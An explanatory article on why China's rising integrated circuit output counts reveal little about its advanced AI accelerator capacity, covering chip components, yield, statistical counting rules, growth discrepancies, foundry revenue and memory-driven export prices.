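# How far growth in domestic chip output adds to advanced AI accelerator capacity

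## What an AI accelerator is made of, and why a chip count says little about it

An AI accelerator is a processor for training or running artificial intelligence models. It normally combines one or more computing chips with very fast memory in a single component. Accelerators belong to the much larger family of integrated circuits (ICs), which are electronic circuits on a single piece of semiconductor. Several governments publish how many ICs their factories make, and China does so every month. Chinese factories made 279.8 billion ICs in the first half of 2026, 23.1% more than a year earlier, as Zheng reported in *China's integrated circuit output rises 23.1% in first half* (2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million accelerators in all of 2026. This is a median estimate based mainly on how much memory the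 company can get.

Doubling the half-year total gives about 560 billion circuits a year, so Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators make up roughly three in every million. If Huawei doubled its production and nothing else changed, China's IC output would rise by about 0.0003%. The official growth rate is reported to one decimal place, and raising it by 0.1 percentage points would take some 450 million extra accelerators, 300 times Huawei's annual production.

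Doubling a half-year figure gives only a rough estimate, but newer data barely change it. Global Times' *China’s electronics manufacturing revenue rises 21.4% as AI demand supports growth* (2026) reports output of 497.6 billion circuits for January to October, which implies nearly 600 billion for the year and 2.5 accelerators per million circuits. Including Huawei's Chinese rivals, such as Cambricon, would not change the result much either, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the country's AI computing output.

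The ratio is so small because the count gives every unit the same weight. It covers finished circuits, cut and packaged, and according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2024) it includes the chips in smart cards and electronic tags. Export prices give some idea of the typical unit. According to customs data cited in Tom's Hardware's *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*, China exported 179.44 billion circuits for $177.28 billion in the first half of 2026, or about a dollar each. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, one of Huawei's newest accelerators, which counts the same as a tag chip in the output statistics.

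### From blank wafer to finished package

Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, designs the 950DT but is "fabless", meaning it has no fabrication plant, or fab, of its own. It sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. For the 950 series, that is mostly SMIC, China's largest foundry. The two have to work closely from early on because a design fits only one factory's process. According to *The global semiconductor value chain* (Kleinhans and Baisakova, 2020), moving a chip from Samsung's 7 nm process to that of TSMC, the big Taiwanese foundry, would require engineers to redesign almost all of it, which takes years for an advanced chip.

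The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. Over hundreds of steps, machines deposit thin layers of material, project the circuit pattern onto them with light (lithography) and etch away what the design does not need. The result is a grid of identical rectangles, called dies, which a saw then cuts apart. "Chip" can mean either the bare die or the finished component, which causes a lot of confusion in discussions of output.

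How densely the foundry can pack transistors onto a die depends on its process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes have labels such as 28 nm or 7 nm, and a smaller number means a newer process and denser circuits. The number no longer gives the size of anything on the chip. *The chip landscape*, a survey of world chip factories by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), explains that below 14 or 16 nm, progress came to depend more on new transistor structures and marketing decisions than on straightforward shrinking.

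A 950DT needs two logic dies, the ones that do the arithmetic, of about 400 mm² each. By area, a 300 mm wafer has room for at most 175 of them, and in practice for fewer, since rectangles do not fill a circle. Not all of these will work. Tiny defects ruin some, and the share that survives is the yield. If defects fall at random with an average of D per square millimetre, the chance that a die of area A escapes them all is

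yield = e^(−D × A)

so yield falls exponentially as dies get larger. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm². Suppose that 70% of those dies work. With the same density of defects, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would. Putting other sizes into the formula gives about 35% for a 400 mm² die and 18% for one of 665 mm², the size of the logic dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable accelerator of 2025. The 70% is an assumption, so none of these percentages measures what SMIC achieves. They do show why Huawei would want smaller dies for a chip that depends on SMIC, which is how Epoch AI explains the change.

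The memory comes from a different factory, and usually from a different company. DRAM is the short-term memory that holds the data a device is working on. Ordinary DRAM sits some distance away on the circuit board and passes data through relatively few wires, so an accelerator's arithmetic units would be idle much of the time. The usual solution is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM dies placed right beside the logic die and joined to it by a very wide connection. The 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT uses four 24-gigabyte stacks. China's main HBM producer is CXMT, a memory company that, like its foreign competitors, both designs and fabricates its own chips.

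Two logic dies and four memory stacks must still be joined to make an accelerator. The thousands of fine wires between them are too dense for a circuit board, so a packaging firm mounts everything on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring and no computing circuits. It then encloses the assembly in a protective package that a server maker can attach to a board. Joining dies this closely is called advanced packaging. This step has its own yield, and each failure also wastes good logic dies and memory. In one of its calculations for earlier Ascend chips, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work. It also allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to the finished accelerator, so a new production line that starts its first wafers in August would add nothing to that year's total.

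### The smallest stage sets the total

Since every accelerator needs a full set of parts, a simple rule gives the number that a country or company can finish in a given period:

finished accelerators = packaging yield × the smallest of (sets of good logic dies, sets of good memory stacks, packaging slots)

A set is enough of one component for one accelerator, here two logic dies or four memory stacks. A packaging slot is the capacity to assemble one accelerator. The stage with the fewest sets or slots is the binding stage. The monthly figures in the table are invented to illustrate this rule, and they assume a packaging yield of 80% except in the last row.

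| Case | Logic sets | Memory sets | Packaging slots | Finished accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 32,000 |
| Logic output doubles | 200,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 32,000 |
| Packaging slots double | 100,000 | 40,000 | 120,000 | 32,000 |
| Memory output doubles | 100,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 | 48,000 |
| Packaging yield rises to 90% | 100,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 36,000 |

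At the starting point, memory supply limits accelerator output. Doubling the foundry's output of logic dies adds no accelerators, because there is no memory for the extra dies. Doubling the memory supply raises accelerator output by only half, because packaging capacity then becomes the limit. A better packaging yield raises output in every case, because it applies to every unit that reaches the end of the line.

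The rule has to count stocks and imports as well as new production. Parts can be stored, so a surplus of dies this year can become accelerators next year if the memory arrives. Stocks matter a great deal for China. According to Epoch AI, Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American export controls cut off the supply in December 2024, and Huawei was still building accelerators from them in 2026. A designer can also use a different kind of memory. Huawei's 950PR has the same logic dies as its 950DT, but replaces HBM with what is probably a slower and more plentiful kind of DRAM. This avoids the HBM shortage, but the resulting chip suits fewer tasks.

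The rule also assumes that someone will buy every accelerator the factories can finish. That assumption seems safe for Huawei in 2026, because the company admitted at its Connect conference in September that supply could not keep up with demand, as Peddie reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

OECD data suggest that a country with many chip factories can't simply switch some of them to the stage that limits accelerator output. Of the 48 fabs in the OECD's database that can make advanced logic, defined as anything below 20 nm, all but about two (96%) make nothing else. Of the 79 that can make DRAM or NAND, the flash memory that stores data long-term, more than 88% make no other type. Older lines are much more flexible, and most fabs for mature logic can also make analog or power chips, but that flexibility doesn't extend to the chips an accelerator needs.

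Counting wafers instead of finished circuits solves part of the problem. A fab's size is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it can begin to process, and analysts often convert this to 200 mm equivalents to add up different kinds of fabs. On that basis, the OECD puts China's capacity at 4.23 million wafers a month for mature logic and 0.39 million for advanced logic. These figures are rough, because a fab that makes several types of chip is counted under each type and the data probably miss some Chinese capacity. Unlike unit counts, though, they separate fabs that could make an accelerator's logic dies from fabs that could not. But wafer starts don't account for die size, yield or packaging, and the OECD warns that the spread of advanced packaging makes wafer capacity alone an increasingly incomplete measure.

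### Three meanings of "domestic"

"Domestic" output can mean output from factories in a country, output by the country's own firms, or output that contains no foreign parts. The three may coincide for a simple chip but can differ widely for an accelerator.

National production statistics normally follow territory. The OECD also assigns each fab to the country where it stands, regardless of ownership, so Samsung's memory fabs in China add to Chinese capacity and TSMC's fabs in the United States add to American capacity. Territory is ambiguous, however, when the stages of production take place in different countries. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, the China Semiconductor Industry Association advised that under Chinese customs rules a circuit originates where its wafer was fabricated, according to TrendForce's *China’s Semiconductor Industry Reportedly Sets Early Stance on Tariffs*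 (2025). The advice applies to both packaged and unpackaged circuits, according to SMM's *Urgent Notice from the China Semiconductor Industry Association* (2025). The output count, however, includes circuits only after packaging. A die made in Taiwan and packaged by a Chinese firm in Jiangsu is therefore Taiwanese for customs purposes, but would presumably count as a finished unit in China's output.

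Epoch AI's 1.5 million accelerators are domestic in the sense that a Chinese firm designs and sells them, but their parts can be foreign. In October 2025, the research firm TechInsights took apart several samples of the Ascend 910C and found logic dies from TSMC and components from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, including an older type of HBM, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Those accelerators added to Huawei's output, but they don't show that Chinese factories could have made the dies or the memory inside them.

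The strictest sense of "domestic", an accelerator without foreign parts, matters most under export controls because it indicates what a country could keep making once its stocks ran out and its suppliers stopped delivering. An even stricter definition would also exclude foreign machines, chemicals and design software. By that standard, no country had a domestic chip industry when Kleinhans and Baisakova surveyed the field in 2020. American designers relied on Taiwanese foundries, and the foundries relied on equipment and materials from the United States, Europe and Japan.

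## How official statistics count integrated circuits

China's monthly figure counts chips at the packaging plant, the last factory on their route. The National Bureau of Statistics of China explained this on its website in September 2024, after someone asked why the statistical yearbook and the trade data use different Chinese words for the same circuit. The bureau replied that the count excludes wafers and includes logic, memory and analog circuits, micro-devices such as processors, special-purpose circuits, sensor circuits, microwave circuits, hybrid circuits, and smart-card and tag chips. It referred the questioner to other authorities about the word in the trade data, so the reply offers no way to convert between the bureau's count and the trade count.

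The detailed rules are in a manual for industrial returns, which the national bureau writes and provincial bureaus print with local additions. The edition for Fujian province, *工业统计报表制度* (Fujian Bureau of Statistics, 2024), contains the monthly forms for 2025 and a product catalogue. Finished circuits have one code, with subtotals for memory, logic and analog chips. An accelerator would presumably count as logic, together with far simpler chips. Wafers have a separate code, with subtotals by diameter from 4 to 12 inches (300 mm), so the bureau also collects a figure closer to what fabs produce. Diameter is a poor guide to process node, though, since a 300 mm wafer can carry 7 nm processors or much older designs.

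The monthly table of major products omits both the subtotals and the wafers. *Industrial Production Operation in June 2026* (National Bureau of Statistics of China, 2026) lists integrated circuits on a single line, in units of 100 million pieces. An official of the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026) linked the 23.1% growth to demand for high-end computing and memory chips, but readers could not check this claim against the table.

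The manual also includes an annual return on which firms report their capacity to make cement, steel, cars, solar cells, mobile phones and a few dozen other products, but not integrated circuits. This omission matters to anyone who reads the circuit count as a sign of capacity.

### Which firms report, and when a chip counts

The monthly return covers only industrial firms with at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) in annual revenue from their main business. Xinhua's *China's high-tech manufacturing powers October industrial growth* (2026) gives the same threshold for November 2026. The bureau collects annual output from smaller firms for some products, including salt, bicycles and fax machines, but not for circuits. A plant that can package accelerators is unlikely to be that small, so the threshold probably makes little difference here. A growing firm must also join the official register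 before it can report, which may delay the first figures from a new factory.

Military secrecy leaves a gap of unknown size in the statistics. Firms with classified status do not file the monthly return, and their annual forms do not include the physical output of individual products. Under the Shanghai Bureau of Statistics' *工业统计报表制度* (2024), the same manual with that city's additions, defence companies report their civilian and dual-use products but not purely military ones.

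Firms enter their figures online, usually between the 7th and the 11th of the following month. They file no return for January, so the first figure each year covers January and February together. In 2025 it was 76.7 billion circuits, according to DBnomics' *Integrated Circuits* (2025), a copy of the bureau's series in a public database. The 2025 forms expired in January 2026, but the bureau's notes to its June 2026 figures describe the same revenue threshold and January exemption, so the other rules probably still apply.

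A chip counts once it has passed inspection and entered the warehouse. It has to meet the national or ministry standard or, where none exists, the standard set by the responsible authority or the order contract. Chips that fail and samples destroyed in testing do not count, so the statistics do not show yield. Two factories that produce the same number of good accelerators report the same output, even if one discards half of what it makes and the other a tenth. Good chips from a trial run count even before the line officially opens, and so do chips that a company keeps for its own products.

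Stacked memory is harder to count. The memory company tests and sells an HBM stack as a finished product, but the accelerator maker uses it as a component. The manual's rules on product output do not mention such stacks. If each stack counts as a separate circuit, a 950DT with four Chinese-made stacks adds five units to national output; otherwise it adds one. Even at five units each, 1.5 million accelerators would make up about 0.0013% of the annual total.

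### Who counts a chip that passes through several firms

Chips often do not belong to the plant that packages them. A designer typically buys processed wafers from a foundry and sends them to a packaging firm, which charges a fee for its work. The designer and the packager could both claim the finished chip as their output, so the manual has a general rule for goods that one firm processes for another:

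| Customer that supplies the materials | Firm that counts the output |
|---|---|
| Foreign company | Processor |
| Chinese company outside industry | Processor |
| Chinese industrial company | Customer |

This rule depends on whether the packager buys the dies. If it receives them without paying and returns finished chips for a fee, it is processing for someone else and the table applies. If it buys the dies and sells the chips back, it is producing on its own account and counts the chips itself, whoever the customer is.

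Two other provisions broaden the count. Products that contain imported materials or key parts count as domestic output wherever they are sold, even if a factory only assembles them from an imported kit. The output of foreign-owned plants on Chinese territory also counts in full, including that of plants with investors from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

These provisions apply to all of industry, from yarn to ships, and do not mention dies or chip packaging, so what follows is inference from the general rules.

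If TSMC makes a die in Taiwan and a plant in Jiangsu packages it, the die is an imported key part, so the finished chip should add one unit to Chinese output. The die's ownership affects only who reports the chip. The packaging plant would report it if the owner were an American designer, but a Chinese industrial company would report its own. By the same reasoning, the Ascend 910Cs in which TechInsights found Taiwanese dies and South Korean memory were Chinese circuits for statistical purposes, provided they were packaged in China.

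The same chip can add different amounts to the value of industrial output. A packager that works for a fee reports only the fee, while one that buys the die reports the full price of the chip, including the imported die. Either way, the chip adds one to the unit count, the same as a chip for which all the work was done in China.

If SMIC processes a wafer in Shanghai and a plant in Malaysia packages the dies, the wafer counts under the separate code for wafers. The chips should add nothing to circuit output because no Chinese factory finished them, even though the most difficult steps took place in Shanghai. However, if a Chinese industrial company owns the wafers and pays the Malaysian plant a fee, the processing rule, read literally, would let that company count the chips. This reading is doubtful because the manual also requires firms to report by the place where they operate, and the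 rule seems meant for processors inside China.

Customs origin depends on where the wafer was made, so the chip from Malaysia is Chinese and the one from Jiangsu is not, the reverse of how output data classify them. A total of "Chinese chips" based on output data therefore covers different chips from one based on certificates of origin.

Which firm counts a chip from a designer without a factory depends on whether statisticians classify the designer as an industrial company. The Fujian Bureau of Statistics manual offers only indirect evidence. Its definition of spending on information technology lists circuit design among the services a firm may buy, alongside system integration and IT consulting. This suggests a company that only designs chips belongs to the service sector. It would then be a customer outside industry, and the packaging firm would count its chips.

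Huawei's case is less clear because it also manufactures equipment and may well report as an industrial company. If so, it should count the accelerators it sends out for packaging. If its design arm HiSilicon places the order instead, the packager might have to report them. Either way, each accelerator should be counted once if both sides apply the rule in the same way. Otherwise, national output could include it twice or not at all.

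### Why official growth does not match the published totals

The official growth rate of 23.1% for the first half of 2026 allows a simple check. If output was 279.8 billion circuits, then output a year earlier must have been

279.8 ÷ 1.231 = 227.3 billion

But *上半年规上电子信息制造业增加值同比增长11.1%* (2025), in the trade newspaper China Electronics News, gives the figure published at the time as 239.5 billion. Growth between the two published totals is only 16.8%, and the missing 12.2 billion circuits are far too many to be explained by rounding.

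A year earlier, the discrepancy was in the opposite direction. The table compares both years and adds the figures for June alone. The June 2025 figure comes from Project Blue's *China’s integrated circuit production reaches a historic high* (2025). Output is in billions of circuits.

| Period | Published output | Official growth | Year-earlier output this implies | Year-earlier output as published | Growth between published totals |
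|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 239.5 | 8.7% | 220.3 | 207.1 | 15.6% |
| First half of 2026 | 279.8 | 23.1% | 227.3 | 239.5 | 16.8% |
| June 2025 | 45.1 | 15.8% | 38.9 | 36.2 | 24.6% |
| June 2026 | 51.7 | 18.8% | 43.5 | 45.1 | 14.6% |

The official rates show a sharp acceleration between the two half-years, while the published totals show nearly steady growth.

The notes to the bureau's June 2026 figures explain in general terms how it calculates growth. The group of reporting firms changes every year, as some grow past the revenue threshold and others shrink, close or lose their licences. The bureau therefore calculates growth for a set of firms that is as consistent as possible, rather than dividing by last year's published total. It also removes duplicates, because some company groups had counted the same output in more than one region.

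The manual helps show how these changes affect official growth. A firm that joins the survey reports its own output for the previous year, which was not in the old total. This raises the year-earlier base, so official growth is lower than growth calculated from the two years' totals, as in 2025. A firm that closes stays in the figures until the next annual return and then leaves the register. Its past output also leaves the base, so official growth is higher, as in 2026. Removing duplicates has the same effect. The bureau normally locks year-earlier figures, but firms can correct those for product output.

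The bureau's notes contain no amounts, so we don't know how much each of these contributed. In 2025 the implied base was 13.2 billion circuits above the published one, and in 2026 it was 12.2 billion below. Because the two gaps are similar in size, perhaps a block of output of roughly that size entered the survey in 2025 and left it again by 2026. This could happen if a large group double-counted its output for a year before the bureau noticed.

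Growth over the two years combined is consistent with this explanation. The official rates compound to 33.8%, and the published totals for 2024 and 2026 give 35.1%, so the two methods nearly agree when the 2025 total is left out. If that total is anomalous, the acceleration is real and the official rates measure it better. The bureau has not confirmed any of this, and other combinations of entries, exits and corrections could produce the same numbers.

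Annual totals need the same caution. *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026) puts output at 484.28 billion circuits in 2025. That is 7.3% more than the 451.42 billion for 2024, less than half the growth rate shown by the published first-half totals. Subtracting the first halves leaves 244.8 billion for the second half of 2025 and 244.3 billion for the second half of 2024, which is almost no growth. It seems more likely that the 2025 total already contains a lower, corrected first half than that growth suddenly stopped, though the latter is possible. If the corrected first half was 227.3 billion, second-half output grew by about 5%. In any case, the 7.3% compares two totals that may cover different firms, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the growth rate for 2025.

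The totals change even within a single year. In the DBnomics series, the running total for 2024 rose by 56.2 billion between November and December, although December's output was 42.8 billion. The other 13.4 billion must be additions to earlier months. In September the running total rose by 5.6 billion less than that month's output, so the bureau or the firms must have reduced the figures for earlier months.

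### What other measures would register

The table shows roughly how far different Chinese measures would move if Huawei made 3 million accelerators in a year instead of 1.5 million and nothing else changed. It values each accelerator at $20,000, which Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, although some of Huawei's probably cost less.

| Measure | Effect of 1.5 million more accelerators |
|---|---|
| Number of circuits in official output | about +0.0003% |
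| Number of circuits exported, if Huawei exported all of them | about +0.0004% |
| Value of circuits exported, if Huawei exported all of them | about +8% |
| Revenue of electronics manufacturers | a little over +1% |
| Wafer capacity for advanced logic | between 0 and about +2% |

Customs data give both a count and a value for the same goods, so they can reveal price changes that a count alone would miss. According to China Electronics News, China exported 167.8 billion circuits in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it exported 179.44 billion, an increase of 7%, while the value nearly doubled to $177.28 billion. The average price must therefore have risen by well over half, either because similar chips became more expensive or because the mix of chips changed.

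Customs values are limited as a measure of accelerators because they leave out chips made and sold within China. If Huawei sold all of its additional accelerators to Chinese data centres, exports would not change. Imports might fall if those buyers would otherwise have ordered from Nvidia. The customs count of exports for the first half of 2026 equals 64% of the output count, but this doesn't mean China exported 64% of its output, because exports can include chips that only pass through the country.

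Revenue figures avoid the problem of borders. Electronics manufacturers above the reporting threshold took in 8.04 trillion yuan in the first half of 2025, and $30 billion worth of accelerators would be about 200 billion yuan. That amount would be visible in the total, but hard to distinguish from a good month for phones, computers or televisions, which the industry also makes.

The United States has no close equivalent of China's headline count. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, publishes a monthly index of industrial production that includes semiconductors and tracks changes in real output. For products that improve quickly, the usual method is to divide the value of production by a price index that adjusts for quality:

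real output = value of production ÷ quality-adjusted price

Suppose a factory ships the same number of chips at the same price as last year, but each chip performs twice as well. Full adjustment for quality halves the price index and doubles real output, while a unit count stays the same. The adjusted figure is much closer to what matters for AI, but it depends on how well statisticians can value a better chip, and any error in the price index leads directly to an error in real output.

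If factories in the United States doubled their production of accelerator dies, the index would rise by roughly those dies' share of American semiconductor output. With a hypothetical share of 10%, it would rise by about 10%. But the index covers only production in the United States, so it would barely change if Nvidia doubled its sales with dies from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan.

South Korea also publishes a production index for semiconductors, which weights the output of different products by their economic importance in a base year. Its chip industry specialises in memory, so a worldwide doubling of accelerator output would affect the index mainly through HBM. The size of the effect is harder to predict, because a product that was minor in the base year can carry too little weight until statisticians update the index, and because the effect also depends on whether they measure memory in chips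 or in bits.

Industry counts of wafer capacity come closest to describing the factories themselves. A rough estimate of the wafers needed for Huawei's extra accelerators can use the 950DT's figures of at most 175 logic dies per wafer and two dies per accelerator, with a purely illustrative yield of 35%. One wafer then provides about 30 accelerators, so 1.5 million accelerators need about 49,000 wafers a year, or about 4,100 a month. That is around 9,200 a month in 200 mm equivalents, a little over 2% of the 0.39 million that the OECD attributes to China for advanced logic.

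Measured capacity would rise by that much only if SMIC built new lines for the purpose. If it took the wafers from phone processors, or if its yield doubled, accelerator output could double with no change in measured capacity. The figure for logic capacity would also exclude any expansion in memory or packaging, even if either had been limiting production.

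## What the growth in output consists of

Chinese factories made 108.72 billion integrated circuits in 2015 and 484.28 billion in 2025, according to Wang, an average growth of 16% a year. Growth in 2026 has been faster and steady. It was officially 23.1% for the first half and 23.3% for the first nine months, according to *What China's January-October Data Says About its Growth* (廖, 2026), and Global Times reported 23% for the first ten months. By the end of October, the factories had already made more circuits than in all of 2025.

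Wang links the decade's growth to new capacity for mature-node chips, memory, packaging and chipmaking equipment. Advanced logic is not on the list.

### Which chips the factories are adding

The statistics bureau's monthly table does not break this growth down by product. The big foundries' accounts are the best substitute. They cover only part of the industry and show revenue instead of units, but they break it down by type of chip.

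Hua Hong, a large Shanghai foundry, gives the most detail. It specialises in processes that offer features such as high-voltage tolerance, which very small transistors do little to improve. The table shows its revenue in the last quarter of 2025, from Hua Hong Semiconductor's *Reports 2025 Fourth Quarter Results* (2026).

| Product group | Main sources of growth | Revenue, $ million | Growth on a year earlier | Increase, $ million |
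|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with built-in permanent memory | Microcontrollers, smart-card chips | 180.2 | 31.3% | 43.0 |
| Analog and power management | Power-management chips | 173.8 | 40.7% | 50.3 |
| Power discretes | Single transistors for switching power | 168.9 | 2.4% | 3.9 |
| Logic and radio | Image sensors | 80.4 | 19.2% | 12.9 |
| Separate permanent memory | Flash | 56.6 | 22.9% | 10.6 |
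| Total | | 659.9 | 22.4% | 120.7 |

The first two groups account for 77% of the increase. Microcontrollers are small processors that control devices such as washing machines and car windows, and power-management chips supply each part of a device with the right voltage. Power discretes are single components and presumably fall outside the official IC count. Smart-card chips are so cheap that they probably make up a much larger share of Hua Hong's units than of its revenue. Display drivers, which control a screen's pixels, are also typical mature-node products, but Hua Hong doesn't list them separately.

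Almost all of the growth came from old technology. Processes labelled 90 or 95 nm and those of 65 nm or below together contributed $115 million of the $121 million increase. Processes of 350 nm and above, a generation that was new in the mid-1990s, still accounted for 31% of revenue. Computing customers made up 1.5%, and their additional purchases were mainly ordinary power transistors and microcontrollers.

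SMIC matters more for accelerators, because it makes most of the logic dies for Huawei's 950 series, but its accounts are less informative. 凤凰网财经's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026) gives the breakdown of wafer revenue for the third quarter of 2026:

| Use of the chips | Share, third quarter of 2025 | Share, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 43.4% | 40.6% |
| Industry and cars | 11.9% | 19.3% |
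| Computers and tablets | 15.2% | 18.3% |
| Smartphones | 21.5% | 14.3% |
| Connected and wearable devices | 8.0% | 7.5% |

From these shares, 凤凰网财经 calculates that revenue from industry and cars more than doubled, to about $590 million, while revenue from smartphones fell by around 10%. The breakdown does not list accelerators separately. Each category also includes chips made on different nodes. For example, a phone's 7 nm processor and its charging chip would both count under smartphones.

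Until 2022 SMIC published revenue by node, but it combined 28 nm and newer processes in one figure, so readers couldn't isolate revenue from the most advanced processes. It now reports revenue by wafer size. 300 mm wafers account for 78.9% of wafer revenue, but they can carry anything from power chips to 7 nm processors. SMIC does not publish capacity, shipments or yield for its 7 nm class processes.

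Outsiders also cannot work out the advanced part from the total. The 49,000 wafers a year estimated earlier for 1.5 million accelerators come to roughly 28,000 a quarter in 200 mm equivalents, while SMIC sold 3.03 million in the third quarter. Doubling Huawei's orders would therefore raise SMIC's total by less than 1%. The total rose by 21.4% over the year, so most of the additional wafers must have been used for other chips.

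In August, SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributed the company's growth to demand for "AI-related supporting chips", according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). In November he identified these as BCD chips, specialty memory and controllers, as Ma (2026) reported in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. BCD is a process that puts precise analog circuits, digital logic and high-power transistors on one die, mainly for power management. An AI server needs many such chips to power and control its accelerators, so the demand does come from AI, but the chips are mature-node products, not accelerators.

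*中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*, a brokerage note (付 and 王, 2026), reports that SMIC reassigned capacity from phone chips and some consumer chips to specialty memory and BCD, a process used for power chips, and that the gap between demand and capacity was still widening. The bureau's official linked the growth in output to high-end computing and memory chips. Those may well be where the money came from, but power chips, microcontrollers and card chips seem to better explain the growth in the number of units.

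Ordinary memory hardly appears in the foundries' accounts, because companies such as CXMT make it in their own fabs. CXMT's revenue passed 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, nearly five times SMIC's $3.19 billion, according to a headline carried with 第一财经's *华虹宏力：第三季度净利润8.35亿元，同比增长136.14%* (2026). Memory prices had risen steeply, so we can't infer from its revenue how many chips CXMT made.

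### How much of the boom is price

Chinese chip exports have grown far faster in value than in number. In the first half of 2026 their value in yuan rose 88.7%, according to China Daily's *China's export of integrated circuit expands 88.7% in H1* (2026), while the number of circuits rose only 7%. Dividing growth in value by growth in units gives the change in the average price:

1.887 ÷ 1.069 = 1.765

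The average exported circuit therefore cost about 76% more, counting any change in the mix of chips.

The gap between growth in export value and growth in unit output has since widened. In dollars, exports rose 99.5% in January to July, and October exports were $39.6 billion, 137.1% more than a year earlier, as 金融界's *海关总署：10月集成电路出口395.94亿美元 同比增137.1%* (2026) reported. Growth in unit output stayed at about 23% throughout.

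Memory explains nearly all of the rise in export value. Xinhua's *AI 시대 순풍 타고...中 집적회로 산업 고속 성장세* (2026) puts IC exports for January to July at $216 billion, already more than the $201.9 billion for all of 2025. It also cites a trade monitor from a laboratory at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, in which memory makes up 70.1% of the value of semiconductor exports, after growth of 221.7%. Applying that share to the $216 billion gives a rough split:

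| Value of exports, $ billion | January–July 2025 | January–July 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 47 | 151 | 104 |
| All other circuits | 61 | 65 | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 216 | 108 |

The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. On these figures, memory accounts for 97% of the increase, and exports of everything else rose by only 5 or 6%. The true figure for other circuits may be even lower, because the 70.1% is memory's share of all semiconductor products, including non-ICs such as single transistors, and its share of ICs alone should be somewhat higher.

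The rise in memory prices is harder to estimate because the number of memory chips surely grew too. But the number of exported circuits of all kinds increased by only 7% in the first half, so Chinese plants are unlikely to have shipped three times as many memory chips. Phone prices also suggest that memory became more expensive. On 1 September several Chinese phone makers raised the prices of many models by 500 to 1,000 yuan, and people in the industry named memory as the main reason, according to Xinhua. Some of this export income belongs to foreign companies, since Samsung and SK Hynix both run large memory fabs in China.

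Higher prices have an even stronger effect on profits. Zhang and Qi (2026), in *China's semiconductor profits soar 18.5-fold in Jan-July*, report that IC industry profits rose 18.5-fold, partly because of rising prices. When profits start from a low level, they can grow this much without any increase in output. For example, an industry with revenue of 100 and costs of 98 has a profit of 2. If prices rise by 35% while volume and costs stay the same, revenue is 135 and profit is 37, which is 18.5 times as much. The real industry also sold more chips and its costs changed, so the example shows only that profit growth is a poor measure of output growth.

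The statistics bureau named memory chips among the industries behind the doubling of electronics profits in the first ten months of the year (Yin, 2026, *China's industrial profits rise 16% in first 10 months*).

Volume contributed more than price to the foundries' growth. SMIC's third-quarter revenue rose 33.9% from a year earlier, with wafer sales up 21.4% and revenue per wafer up about 11%, by 凤凰网财经's calculation. The company attributes part of the increase per wafer to a different mix of products. SMIC's managers expected revenue to grow another 4 to 6% in the fourth quarter, about half from shipments and half from prices and mix, according to 付 and 王. They saw no basis for raising the price of chips for phones and cheaper consumer goods, where demand remained weak.

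Hua Hong's revenue rose 19.9% in the third quarter of 2026 and its wafer shipments rose 11.5%, according to the company's results, so revenue per wafer rose about 7.5% because of changes in price and product mix. Both years' figures include Huali Microelectronics, a foundry Hua Hong took over in September, so the purchase does not inflate the growth. Hua Hong had raised prices most for microcontrollers, followed by flash and power management chips, according to 杨 (2026) in *华虹宏力2026Q3净利8.35亿元，暴涨136%*.

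The memory boom explains most of the jump in export value and much of the jump in profits, but not the 23% rise in units, which required factories to finish more chips. The growth in foundry shipments suggests that much of this increase came from mature-node wafers. Unit counts also depend on chip size. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 35,000 chips of 2 mm², but would provide only about 30 working accelerators of the 950DT's design at the illustrative yield of 35%.

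This difference in numbers also distorts self-sufficiency estimates based on volume. Zhang and Qi cite Goldman Sachs data that put China's chip self-sufficiency at roughly 70% in June 2026, up from 38% in January 2010. By that measure, a country that made all its own card chips but imported every accelerator would be almost entirely self-sufficient.

### How mature and advanced production differ

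A transistor is a switch in which an electrode called the gate controls the current through a silicon channel. At 28 nm and above, the channel is normally flat and the gate lies on top of it. When such a transistor is made much smaller, the gate can no longer fully control the current, and some leaks through even when the switch is off. Starting with the 16 and 14 nm generation, foundries solved this by standing the channel upright as a thin fin with the gate around three sides. This design is called a FinFET, and all 7 nm processes use it. In the newest processes, the gate surrounds the channel completely.

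Smaller structures also take more steps to make. Lithography tools project the pattern for each layer of the chip from a plate called a mask, and complex layers can need several masks.

| | Mature node | Advanced node |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor | Usually flat | Fin, or gate on all sides |
| Masks per chip | Roughly 40 to 50 at 28 nm, often fewer at older nodes | Roughly 80 at 7 nm with conventional lithography |
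| Lithography for the finest layers | Single exposures with ultraviolet light | Several exposures per layer, or extreme ultraviolet light |
| Investment per 1,000 wafers a month | About $90 million (28 nm) | About $600 million (5 nm) |
| Price of a 300 mm wafer | About $2,900 (28 nm) | About $9,300 (7 nm) |
| Typical products | Power management, microcontrollers, display drivers, sensors, card chips | Phone processors, server processors, logic dies for accelerators |

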